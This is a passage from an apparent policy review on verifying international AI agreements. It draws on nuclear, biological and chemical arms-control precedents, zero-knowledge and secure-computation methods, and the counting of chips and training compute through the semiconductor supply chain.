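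In some ways, chips are easier to track than uranium. Each chip can carry its own serial number, and inspectors can count them exactly, whereas a nuclear plant always loses some powder in its pipes. The most advanced chips also come from a few factories, while Baker notes that uranium and the facilities that process it are relatively decentralised.

Hidden chips are harder to find than the enrichment of uranium to weapons grade, which scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can pick up with a cloth. Baker found no obvious equivalent for AI. A data centre uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat, but so do many other buildings.

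It is also harder to tell what chips are for than what uranium is for. Both have mostly civilian uses, but uranium has to be enriched much further for a bomb than for most reactors, and inspectors can measure the difference with an instrument. A chip that trains a forbidden model is physically identical to one that trains a permitted model. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari contrasted AI with sarin, which has no civilian use. They expect AI inspectors to have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, while chemical inspectors can check whether a substance is present. That contrast is overstated for much of the chemical industry. Phosgene, for example, is used to make plastics, so an inspector who finds it in a plastics factory still has to check how much there is and where it goes.

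The most serious difference between nuclear material and a trained model is that the model can be copied. If someone removes 9 kg of plutonium from a plant, the accounts no longer balance, but if someone copies a model, the original is still there and no count changes. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who support controlling AI through its hardware, saw no direct nuclear parallel to this danger and thought copying could undermine such controls.

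Trained models can be copied, which makes them more like germs than nuclear material. A laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from a tiny sample, so there is no equivalent of the 8 kg of plutonium below which inspectors are less concerned. The same equipment can make vaccines or weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly violated, still has no inspectorate. Its members spent years negotiating an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put companies' secrets at risk. Sceptics make the same two objections to verifying AI agreements.

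Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored the verification provisions of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. The Biological Weapons Convention got 18.82, while START I, a 1991 treaty on American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, got 58.69. They attribute the strongest systems more to political conditions than to the danger of the weapons, since the two superpowers had equal reasons to demand inspections and equal means to carry them out. The exact scores depend on weights the team chose, and they measure a treaty's provisions rather than how often violations are detected. But the low score for biological weapons supports the modest point, relevant to AI, that extreme danger does not by itself lead to inspections.

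Hatz defends the nuclear analogy without claiming that the technologies are very similar. She argues that it gives researchers a vocabulary, helps them recognize policies likely to fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These are good reasons to keep studying nuclear history, but they don't show that any particular tool would work on a chip. Her review left out works that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, so it is probably better evidence of how researchers use the comparison than of how many reject it.

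### Baker's study of the nuclear record

Baker, who was at Stanford University, published his study in April 2023. He had found no earlier research that looked closely at the verification side of the nuclear analogy. He did most of the work as a contractor for OpenAI, one of the companies that a treaty on AI development would regulate. He compared three types of agreement:

| Type of agreement | How states verify it | Record |
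|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation: states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them | Material accounts, IAEA inspections and intelligence tips | No known major failure under the Additional Protocol. The older system missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. |
| Limits on American and Soviet (later Russian) weapons | Satellites, exchanges of data and, from 1987, mutual inspections | Under the treaties with inspections, one alleged attempt at a serious secret violation, which the United States detected |
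| Bans on nuclear tests | A worldwide network of about 300 sensors, plus states' own instruments | The network detected all six known North Korean tests |

In each category, Baker found that the strongest widely used system had no known major failures. This is encouraging, but few states have tested those systems. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a nuclear weapons programme with the Additional Protocol in force, and it denies having done so. Baker acknowledged that there could be violations the public doesn't know about, but thought there were probably few, because states usually want others to know that they have nuclear weapons.

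In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the INF Treaty, about five years after Russia had started developing it. Baker tentatively considers the monitoring adequate, because Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles even five years after the accusation, and on that basis it would pass Nitze's test. Taking five years to detect a forbidden AI project would almost certainly fail the test, because developers can train several generations of models in that time.

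Baker then looked at what states had argued about when they negotiated inspections. They wanted inspections that worked, but they also wanted to:

- protect state and commercial secrets
- limit costs and disruption
- avoid exposing their forces to attack
- keep their industries competitive
- be able to comply in practice
- respect privacy rights
- avoid passing new laws
- satisfy particular politicians
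- treat all states alike
- preserve their sovereignty

Some of these conflicts led to useful compromises. States without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, so the nuclear powers volunteered to accept IAEA inspections of their own commercial plants. An AI treaty might need a similar offer from the countries with the most data centres. Other compromises had little to do with verification. The New START treaty of 2010 requires the two sides to share missile test data largely because some US senators insisted on it, although the chief American negotiator said inspectors did not need the data.

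### What would have to be ready first

Baker considers rules on AI training that needs huge numbers of specialised chips. He concludes that, with preparation, most of the foreseeable difficulties of verifying these rules would be no worse than ones states had managed in nuclear arms control. He assumes that the chips have a built-in way to help inspectors, such as a log of their activity that shows any tampering. He expects three main difficulties.

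Nuclear arms control offers precedents for handling concerns about secrecy. A treaty might require states to disclose where their data centres are, just as the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were. Data centre owners might not want inspectors near their machines, but New START inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design.

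Another is cost. To estimate how many chips inspectors would have to examine, Baker uses the formula

*n* = log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *M*/*N*)

where *N* is the number of chips in the world that could be used for a violation, *M* is the number a violator would need, and *p* is the desired chance of selecting at least one of the violator's chips. He assumes 2.5 billion chips in total, which he considers very high, and a violation that takes 10,000 chips a year. For a 90 per cent chance of detection, inspectors would have to examine about 580,000 chips a year. If the violation took 100,000 chips, they would need to examine only about 58,000. Baker estimates that the IAEA makes about 140,000 comparable checks a year, in addition to the seals.

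The estimate depends heavily on how many chips the violator uses. If better training methods let a violator manage with 1,000 chips, inspectors would have to examine about 5.8 million. The formula also assumes that inspectors can sample from all the chips, including the violator's. They can do this if a state declares its chips and later moves some of them, because they can pick a serial number at random and ask to see that chip, but they cannot sample chips that were never declared.

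To detect undeclared chip use, Baker adapts other nuclear methods. Inspectors would monitor chip factories' output and purchases, watch the factory gates for undeclared shipments, and look for secret rooms in data centres. They would also collect tips from informants. Baker counts at least five layers of defence against any serious attempt to use many chips at undeclared sites.

AI inspectors still have no precedents or legal powers. Nuclear inspectors gained theirs gradually. The IAEA first inspected small research reactors, then all declared facilities, and finally began to search for undeclared ones. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones.

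Baker therefore wants engineers to develop, in advance, secure and affordable ways to check hardware that protect the owner's data. Baker also wants states to set up an initial verification system early, even if it has gaps, with enough legal flexibility to close them quickly once governments want to.

Baker's conclusion depends heavily on the engineering. Nuclear history can show that states will tolerate inspectors near secret equipment, but it cannot show that anyone can check what a chip has computed without learning the owner's secrets. Baker himself says that nuclear arms control offers no obvious precedent for this. He also compares the difficulties one at a time, so his argument can rely on one nuclear system that managed secrecy and a different one that managed costs. An AI treaty would have to manage both at once.

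Under the plan to start small, governments might wait for a near miss before strengthening a weak system, as they did with the IAEA, whose powers grew most after Iraq had nearly built a bomb. An AI system could also become dangerous before governments noticed that a near miss had occurred.

Starting small may also be difficult. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools. The equivalent of a list of nuclear material would be a confidential inventory of the hardware in each data centre. Krawec rated its feasibility as low because it needs an international body with the power to demand the inventories. She was more optimistic about a public database of news, research papers and shipping records, which researchers could set up without anyone's permission. The database could help inspectors decide where to look,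 but would not give them access to the sites.

### Who would do the inspecting

Even if states agreed on what to count, they would have to choose between inspecting each other and trusting an international organisation to do it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied this choice using 99 verification provisions from 33 treaties. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an international organisation 47.4 per cent of the time. Andersson Sundén and colleagues see this as strong support for giving a worldwide AI treaty its own inspectorate, although 47.4 per cent is slightly less than half.

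The study also found that every provision forbidding states to interfere with each other's satellites and other monitoring equipment comes from a treaty between two states. A worldwide AI treaty that protected such monitoring would therefore be new, which makes the borrowing look harder. International inspectors were eight to nine times as likely as national ones to use remote monitoring, such as the IAEA's cameras. Remote monitoring suits data centres because inspectors could monitor them continuously instead of visiting every few months. These figures show which arrangements states were willing to sign, but not which ones caught violators.

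Recruitment could also be a problem, because inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. The rules would also need constant revision. Chemical weapons have changed so little that the procedures from 1997 still largely work, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months.

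Their proposed organisation would resemble the OPCW but rely mainly on continuous monitoring of electricity use, chip exports and cloud services. They also want to change how challenge inspections start. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one state has to accuse another, and they say states have avoided doing so when the suspect had a powerful ally. In their design, an unusual pattern of computing would trigger an inspection automatically. No government would have to make an accusation, but companies with innocent reasons for a surge in computing would also face inspections.

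## Proving compliance without revealing secrets, 2014 to 2021

Baker found no nuclear precedent for checking what a chip has computed without learning its owner's secrets. Cryptography offered something closer in the zero-knowledge proof, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in the 1980s (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015). If a state could prove its compliance this way, it would have much less to fear from inspectors, which would ease the transparency-security trade-off. Researchers first tried the idea on nuclear warheads, then on software.

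### A proof with marbles

An ordinary proof usually shows why a statement is true. For example, the easiest way to prove that 91 is not prime is to write 7 × 13, which reveals its factors. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by using random challenges that a liar would probably fail.

Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston of Princeton and Boaz Barak of Microsoft Research explained this with marbles in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012). In Glaser and colleagues' example, Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags contain the same number of marbles, without telling him the number:

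1. Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets. She puts the same large, random number of marbles in both buckets of a pair.
2. Bob chooses nine of the pairs and counts the marbles in them, to check that Alice prepared them honestly.
3. Alice pours one bag into each bucket of the last pair.
4. Bob counts the marbles in those two buckets.

Suppose each bag holds 12 marbles and each of the last two buckets already held 641. Bob counts 653 in both, so he knows the bags match. He never learned that the buckets held 641, so he can't work out that each bag holds 12. If the second bag held only 9 marbles, he would count 653 and 650.

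Alice could hide that difference by preparing one uneven pair, with 641 marbles in one bucket and 644 in the other. But this works only if Bob leaves that pair uncounted, which has a one in ten chance. If they run the procedure three times, her chance of going undetected falls to one in a thousand.

### Checking a warhead without seeing inside

Past treaties limited missiles, submarines and bombers, which inspectors can see. A future treaty might limit warheads in storage, and inspectors would need to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead. A neutron image, which is similar to an X-ray, could confirm this but would also reveal the warhead's design. Engineers had therefore proposed machines that would analyse the image internally and display only a green or red light. The two sides would still have to trust each other, because the host could rig the machine and the inspectors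 could bug it.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston's protocol, published in Nature in 2014, never records the image. An earlier paper, *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* (2013), gives the details. The detectors are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets, some of which turn into bubbles when neutrons pass through. They have no electronics to tamper with. A detector placed behind a warhead gains more bubbles where the warhead lets more neutrons through.

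Before the inspection, the host secretly puts bubbles in each detector, just enough for a real warhead to bring the total to an agreed number. Here is an invented example with three detectors and an agreed total of 1,000:

| Detector | Bubbles loaded in advance | Added by a real warhead | Total with a real warhead | Added by a fake | Total with a fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 420 | 1,120 |
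| 2 | 450 | 550 | 1,000 | 550 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 |

With a real warhead, the inspectors see only the number they already agreed on. With the fake, the first detector shows 1,120. Counts would vary randomly around 1,000, typically by about 32 (the square root of 1,000), so 1,120 is suspiciously high. The preloaded bubbles vary in the same random way, so inspectors can't learn anything about the design from the variation either.

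The host could try to cheat by loading 580 bubbles into the first detector, so that the fake also brings it to 1,000. To prevent this, the host must prepare two sets of detectors. At the last moment, the inspector decides which set to use on the inspected item and which to use on a "template", a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Half the time the rigged set ends up behind the template, where the first detector shows 580 + 300 = 880 instead of 1,000. A cheating host has a 50 per cent chance of getting through one round undetected, but only about a 3 per cent chance of getting through five.

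A panel at Sandia National Laboratories, which does nuclear weapons research for the US government, reviewed the protocol. In *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (2015), Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues praised letting the inspector make a choice at the last minute, because this gives inspectors confidence even when the host owns the equipment.

Their main objection was that matching results prove only that the items are the same. If the template is fake, identical fakes will pass, even if all of them are empty containers. Glaser and colleagues suggested taking the template from a deployed missile, but the host might have put a fake on it to be used as the template. The panel thought inspectors could reduce this risk by selecting several warheads from a large number of missiles and checking that they match.

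The design also stays secret only if the measurement works correctly. If the neutron beam never came on, the inspectors would read 700, 450 and 200, and could subtract these from 1,000 to reconstruct the image. Smaller errors, such as a slightly misplaced warhead, could leak the design gradually over many inspections. The panel suggested shuffling the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles, so that inspectors would not know where each one had been. It did not settle whether the counts alone might still reveal something.

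### The test with metal cubes

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested the method at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory and reported the test in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). They arranged two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium under a metal hood to stand in for a warhead, and placed seven preloaded detectors behind them. They measured one arrangement that matched the template and four that did not, ten times each, and added up the bubbles, for an expected total of 1,191 per detector.

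Counts from the matching arrangement varied about as much as chance would predict. Three of the fakes were easy to detect. One had its left and right sides swapped, and the other two had one steel cube too many or too few. If those arrangements had been genuine, the chance of such large deviations would have been less than one in a trillion.

The fourth fake had an aluminium cube in place of a steel one. A genuine item would deviate that much about 1.3 per cent of the time, so inspectors using a 1 per cent threshold would have accepted the fake. A 5 per cent threshold would have caught it, but would also flag one in twenty genuine items, which the inspectors would have to retest.

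Philippe and colleagues also calculated a host's chance of cheating undetected in a larger inspection. Suppose there are ten items, a genuine template and nine fakes, and the host prepares nine of the ten sets of detectors to match the fakes. The inspector assigns the sets at random, so there is a one in ten chance that the remaining set ends up behind the template and everything matches. Otherwise at least one item is paired with the wrong set. If the test misses such a mismatch 10 per cent of the time, the host escapes detection with a probability of at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Further rounds would reduce this probability.

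The experiment showed that the method can work on simple objects, but it used no nuclear material and only one viewing angle and one neutron energy. Another experiment, reported in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019), placed an extra filter in the beam so that inspectors could learn at most the combined mass and composition of the object and the filter. But *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* (2023) still described the search for the best protocol as unfinished.

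For software, hashes already make this kind of comparison easy. It is harder to prove what a secret program did.

### Proving that everyone faced the same secret rule

Tax authorities have a similar problem when they choose whom to audit. If an authority publishes its rule, tax cheats can adjust their returns to avoid an audit, but if it keeps the rule secret, taxpayers cannot tell whether it made exceptions for people with political connections. Joshua Kroll and colleagues addressed this problem in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), a University of Pennsylvania Law Review article.

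Part of their solution is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The authority publishes a short string computed from a file. The string reveals nothing about the file, but the authority can no longer change the file without being caught. To open the commitment, the authority hands over the file and a secret "opening key". Outsiders can't check guesses about the file without this key, whereas they could with a plain hash.

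The authority then combines three commitments with a zero-knowledge proof. Suppose its secret rule is to audit anyone whose deductions exceed 40 per cent of income:

1. In January, before it has seen any tax returns, the authority publishes commitment A to the rule.
2. In June, it receives a return with an income of $50,000 and deductions of $15,000, and publishes commitment B to that return.
3. The deductions are only 30 per cent of income, so it decides against an audit and publishes commitment C to the decision.
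4. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof that applying the rule in A to the return in B gives the decision in C.

Anyone can check the proof without learning the rule, the return or the decision. If the proofs for a million taxpayers all refer to the same commitment A, the authority must have used the same rule for all of them. If someone challenges a decision later, a court can order the authority to reveal what it committed to.

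A commitment without a proof would be weaker, because the authority could commit to a meaningless file and nobody would know until a court asked to see it. The proof rules this out in advance, but it does not make the rule fair, since an authority could apply a discriminatory rule consistently. Kroll and colleagues noted that further proofs could test for some kinds of unfairness, for example by showing that a credit score would stay the same if the applicant's gender were different.

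If the authority also picks some taxpayers by lottery, it could rerun the lottery until none of its friends were picked. To prevent this, Kroll and colleagues proposed computing all the random choices from a single starting number that the authority does not control, such as one chosen by rolling dice in public. Arms inspectors could use the same method to show a suspicious host that they had chosen sites at random rather than to spy on a particular laboratory.

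A state could adapt the three commitments to an armed drone. A would be the approved targeting program, B an image from the drone's camera, and C the decision to hold fire. The state could then prove that the approved program made this decision about this image, while keeping all three secret. Inspectors would still need evidence that the image came from the camera and that no other program could fire the weapon.

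### Calculating with data that stays secret

*A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies* (Garfinkel, 2021), most of which was written in 2017 at Oxford University, surveyed several ways to achieve "structured transparency" with data. Structured transparency aims to let people learn what they need for security and nothing else. Garfinkel compared it to checking a bag for a bomb with a trained dog, which reveals only whether there are explosives, while an officer who searches the bag sees everything else in it.

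One of these is secure multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate a joint result while keeping their own data secret. In a simple version, three companies have 300, 500 and 200 AI chips and want to tell inspectors only the total. The first company adds a secret random number, say 8,123, to its 300 and passes on 8,423. The second adds its 500 and passes on 8,923, and the third adds its 200 and returns 9,123. The first company subtracts its random number and announces 1,000. No company learns another's count, although the first and third could work out the second's by comparing the number the first sent with the number the third received. More advanced versions protect against this kind of collusion and can do much more complicated calculations.

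Another method, homomorphic encryption, lets someone process encrypted data without decrypting it. The result is also encrypted, so only the holder of the key can read it.

Garfinkel sketched how police might use secure computation to search private data for signs of crime, drawing on a proposal by the machine learning researcher Andrew Trask. He considered monitoring an international agreement just another form of surveillance, so the same parts could serve a treaty that limits the size of AI training runs:

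| Part | In Garfinkel's police example | In an AI inspection |
|---|---|---|
| The data stay with their owner | Technology companies keep their users' records | A data centre keeps its activity logs |
| Both sides run an agreed test | A program looks for signs of a particular crime | A program looks for training runs above the limit |
| Someone independent checks the test | Auditors measure how often it accuses innocent people | Experts from several states try it on sample logs |
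| The answer is limited | The police receive only a list of suspects | Inspectors learn only whether any run was too large |
| Further access needs approval | A judge decides whether the police may see more | A treaty body decides whether inspectors may visit |

The treaty would also have to limit which questions inspectors can ask. If they could ask whether the largest run exceeded a given size, and choose a different size each time, 20 yes-or-no answers could narrow the range of possible sizes by a factor of about a million. That would reveal nearly the exact figure the host wanted to hide.

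Garfinkel thought such methods could eventually make possible agreements that states would otherwise reject as too intrusive. He mentioned chemical inspections, which put companies' secrets at risk, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, where intrusiveness had made negotiations harder. For agreements about algorithms, including those in autonomous weapons, he suggested that states could use zero-knowledge proofs to show that they use only programs with approved features. But a general system for verifying agreements would require very large advances in AI and in the efficiency of secure computation.

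The amount of computation required was a large part of the problem. Garfinkel expected secure multiparty computation to increase the computation needed for an automated search of private data by several orders of magnitude. If the search took 1,000 times as long, a one-hour check would take about six weeks. He noted that computing power had historically grown about a hundredfold per decade, and at that rate it would take 15 years to make up the difference. The Sandia panel estimated that a zero-knowledge proof could also be slow, taking hours or days to prove knowledge of a message with a particular hash without revealing the message. Newer kinds of proof were easier for inspectors to check because they were short and needed no exchange of challenges.

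The same techniques are used in privacy-preserving machine learning, which aims to train or run AI models without exposing private data. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) listed it among ten ways to help outsiders check AI developers' claims about their work, and argued that it could make developers' privacy promises more robust. They recommended that developers share tools for it and measure the tools' performance against common standards, which would help others judge whether the added protection outweighed its drawbacks.

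Brundage and colleagues were mainly concerned with promises to users and the public, but the techniques could also help arms inspectors. For example, inspectors might want to test a drone's targeting model on 3,000 secret images. The owner could train the model to pass if it saw the images, and inspectors who saw the model might learn its weaknesses. A secure computation could run the test and reveal only the number of failures. The inspectors would still have to confirm that the drones in the field use the same model.

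### What a proof cannot show

Garfinkel cautioned that zero-knowledge proofs are no more powerful than ordinary ways of demonstrating a claim. He expected it to be especially difficult to prove that something does not exist, such as banned material anywhere within a country's borders. If a state could not prove this by opening every building to inspectors, it could not prove it with cryptography either.

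All of these methods depend on what the host chooses to present. In the chip example, if the second company has 900 chips but enters 500, a correct calculation still gives the wrong total. The warhead protocol cannot detect a warhead that the host never brings to the inspection. A state might prove that each of its 200 declared training runs was below the limit, then carry out another at an undeclared facility. A commitment can stop the state from altering the list of runs later, but it cannot show that the list was complete.

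Comparing records from different sources can expose some omissions. Researchers in Estonia designed a system to detect tax fraud by comparing the sales and purchases that companies declared, using secure multiparty computation to keep the records confidential. If a buyer declared a purchase that the seller left out, the records would not match. Estonia did not adopt the system, according to Garfinkel, but inspectors could use the same approach to compare chip makers' sales with data centres' purchases. It would fail if both companies hid the sale, which a government that wanted to build a secret data centre could order them to do if it controlled both.

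## Computing power as something inspectors could count, 2018 to 2022

A state can leave software out of its declaration much more easily than a room full of chips. From 2018, a few researchers argued that governments could monitor AI by tracking the hardware it runs on.

### Why hardware began to attract attention

Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, examined where chips come from and who controls them, at a time when writers on AI's social effects usually mentioned faster chips only to explain recent progress. He concluded that hardware and its production are more centralised than software or data, and easier to monitor and control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) credits him as one of the first to draw attention to this.

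Hwang had in mind export controls, support for domestic chip makers, and technical standards rather than inspections. But part of his reasoning also applies to verification. Companies and professional bodies were writing ethical principles for AI, and he expected these to become harder to enforce as more people became able to use the technology. Controls on chips could affect even developers who had never agreed to any principles.

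He also expected computing power to replace some of the data that AI developers need. A robot can practise in a simulation instead of a real warehouse, and a program can learn a competitive game by playing against itself. Both methods need less real-world data and more computation. Where they work, an inspector would learn more about a laboratory's abilities from its chips than from its data.

Hwang warned that this might not last. Researchers were looking for ways to train models on fewer examples and to reuse what a model had learned in one field for another, and either could reduce the need for chips. He added that dependence on hardware might push developers to solve these problems faster. A treaty that limited chips would give them the same incentive.

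Two months after Hwang's paper, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) measured how much computing power the largest training runs used. The amount had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 and grown more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go. If it had doubled every two years, as under Moore's law, it would have grown only sevenfold.

Carey (2018) replied in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments would soon become unaffordable at this rate. Later estimates of the growth rate were lower. Lennart Heim, who began writing about compute and AI policy around this time, helped to recalculate the trend from a larger set of systems, which gave a doubling time of 6.2 months in 2021 and 5.7 months in 2022. Over five years, OpenAI's rate would multiply the compute used in the biggest training run by about 200,000, compared with about 1,500 for a doubling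 every 5.7 months.

Even the slower trend helped inspectors, because leading models were moving out of reach of the garage developers who had worried McGinnis. But the number of chips grows more slowly than the computing power. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the policy think tank IAPS, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 40 per cent of the growth comes from using more chips, 27 per cent from better chips and 33 per cent from longer training. If those shares apply to each doubling, a training run that needs 100 times as much computing power uses only about six times as many chips and lasts four to five times as long, which gives inspectors more time to notice it.

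### The argument made in 2020

Brundage and colleagues applied this thinking to arms control in an appendix to their 2020 report on checking AI developers' claims. They called hardware "uniquely governable, at least in principle", because a chip can perform only "a finite and known number of operations per second", so a count of a state's chips gives an upper limit on the computing it can do. Manufacturers also have to make every chip from physical materials that are "countable, trackable, and inspectable".

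Ideas, data, code and trained models can be copied for almost nothing. But a laboratory that has 1,000 chips and wants 10,000 needs a factory to make the other 9,000 and somebody to deliver them. Brundage and colleagues therefore thought that governments might use the tools they already apply to other physical goods, such as export controls and on-site inspections.

A footnote calls the discussion "exploratory in nature" and warns of major practical challenges. The paper says it is unclear what verification based on hardware would look like or how feasible it would be.

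Their subject was also military AI. The only example they gave was a bottleneck in the manufacture of autonomous weapons, and they suggested in another footnote that states could limit the weapons' physical features, such as range or payload. Counting chips helps little with small drones. The argument for it is much stronger for the training of large models, which the appendix did not discuss.

Calling a chip's speed "known" also assumes that its maker sells the chip openly and that customers have tested it. A state that designed its own chips for a secret programme could understate their speed, so inspectors would have to test some of them.

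### What an auditor could do with a count

In the main part of their report, Brundage and colleagues recommended that at least one AI laboratory account in great detail for the computing power used in a single project, to find out whether others could do the same. Developers often published how much computing power a project had used, but they had no standard way to measure it, so outsiders could not easily compare or check the figures.

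Suppose a laboratory tells an auditor that it trained a model on 1,000 chips for 30 days. Each chip can perform 312 trillion operations a second, which is the top speed of Nvidia's A100, an AI chip released in 2020, when it uses 16-bit numbers. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40 per cent of their top speed. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so the training used

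1,000 × (3.12 × 10<sup>14</sup>) × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 3.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

This is about as much as OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its language model of 2020.

The auditor then visits the data centre and counts 1,500 chips. At the same 40 per cent, the other 500 chips could have performed another 1.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in the month. Brundage and colleagues wrote that an auditor might uncover unreported work in this way, by noticing more computing power than a project had reportedly used.

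There may be an innocent explanation, such as that the chips arrived the week before or were running finished models for customers. The auditor can ask for delivery notes, customer accounts and electricity bills. If each chip draws 400 watts, 500 busy chips use 144,000 kilowatt-hours in 30 days, so a bill could show whether they were idle, but not what they were computing.

Counting chips also leaves the laboratory's other figures unchecked:

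| Chips | Share of top speed | Operations in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (as reported) | 40% | 3.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| 1,500 | 40% | 4.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| 1,000 | 60% | 4.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| 1,500 | 100% | 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

Running the reported chips at 60 per cent of capacity instead of 40 adds as much computing as the 500 extra chips would. Using the chip count alone, the auditor can establish only an upper limit of 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, nearly four times the reported amount. To narrow this down, she needs logs of what the chips did and a way to check that nobody has altered the logs. Some researchers suggested using secure enclaves for that check.

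### Why the operations are hard to add up

Brundage and colleagues listed several reasons why even an honest laboratory might struggle to give a single figure. One is that computers can store a number in 8, 16, 32 or 64 bits. Longer numbers are more precise but need more circuitry, so a chip performs fewer operations on them each second. The A100 is 16 times slower in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic than in its fastest 16-bit mode. The same 1,000 chips, equally busy for the same 30 days, would perform 3.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in the 16-bit mode and 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> in 32-bit arithmetic.

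A treaty limit would therefore need to specify the number format. Developers often mix formats within one training run, using shorter ones where precision matters less, so inspectors would need a separate count for each format or a rule for converting between them. They would have a similar problem if a laboratory used several types of chip.

Another difficulty is that developers often take a model that has already been trained and train it further. Suppose a treaty limits each training run to 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. The laboratory in the example could train for 15 days, save the weights, declare the project finished, and start a second project from those weights for another 15 days. Each project would use 1.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations and obey the limit, but the final model would be the same as if the laboratory had trained it in a single run of 3.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations,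 which the treaty prohibits.

To prevent this, the accounts for a model would have to include the computing that went into the earlier models it was built from. If the laboratory downloaded the starting model from a foreign company, inspectors would need that company's records too. They would also have to keep these accounts separate from the data centre's. If ten products were built from one model and each product's account included the original training, adding the accounts together would count that training ten times.

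Brundage and colleagues did not want to make such detailed reporting compulsory, because it would cost money and a method that worked for one simple project might fail for others. They also left open who should see the results, since companies have commercial secrets and government laboratories have security concerns.

The report did give a reason for optimism, which was that a growing share of computing was taking place in a few companies' very large data centres. If those companies adopted a good method, it would cover much of the world's AI development. The report also asked governments to pay for more computing at universities, partly so that academics could repeat a company's training run and check whether it needed as much computing as the company claimed.

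### A supply chain with few suppliers

An auditor who counts the chips at a site also needs to know how many exist elsewhere. Saif Khan and his co-authors at CSET partly addressed this need by mapping how the semiconductor industry makes chips.

CSET's *AI Chips*, published in April 2020, explained why AI developers need the newest chips. It estimated that specialised AI chips are tens to thousands of times faster and more efficient at AI calculations than general-purpose processors, and that using older AI chips would raise costs at least tenfold, mainly because they consume more electricity. It also argued that general-purpose AI software, data and algorithms were not effective targets for controls, so the attention of governments "naturally falls" on hardware.

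Making a chip often takes more than 1,000 steps. Engineers design the chip with special software. Machines in a factory then build up the circuits layer by layer on a disc of silicon. For each layer, a lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate to print the pattern on a light-sensitive coating, and other machines carve the pattern into the material underneath. Workers then cut the disc into separate chips, package them and test them.

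Few countries can do the difficult steps. Khan, Mann and Peterson (2021), in *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, estimated each country's share of the market, mostly from 2019 data and according to where companies had their headquarters:

| Step | Largest shares | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | United States 96% | Less than 1% |
| Factory equipment | United States 44%, Japan 29%, Europe 23% | 1% |
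| Chip design | United States 47%, South Korea 19% | 5% |
| Fabrication | United States 33%, South Korea 22%, Taiwan 19% | 7% |

These figures cover all kinds of chips, and the market for the most advanced ones is narrower. Supply was most limited in lithography, where only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, made the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. CSET's *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (2019) had already called lithography the key choke-point in China's supply of AI chips.

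Khan wanted to preserve an advantage over China rather than verify a treaty with it. Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, argued that China would find it nearly impossible to develop or maintain advanced chip factories without equipment from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, recommended that these countries and their allies refuse to sell China the most advanced equipment but keep selling it chips for peaceful commercial purposes. They would monitor the chip exports and block those meant for uses such as military AI, nuclear weapons design or surveillance. Khan also considered controls on large purchases of cloud computing, since a customer can rent chips without importing any.

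The same map would help a treaty organisation, because inspectors could start counting chips at the factory. If factory records showed that 100,000 chips had gone to one country, but its declared data centres held only 92,000, inspectors would ask about the other 8,000. The IAEA accounts for plutonium in the same way.

However, the two uses of the supply chain may conflict. Verification would work best if China kept buying chips from factories whose output inspectors could count, but refusing to sell to China gives it more reason to build its own factories, whose records it might not share. Khan thought that China would fail to do this for the foreseeable future without foreign equipment. In early 2021, he estimated that the most advanced production in China was small in scale and three generations and six years behind the leaders.

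### Monitoring without inspectors

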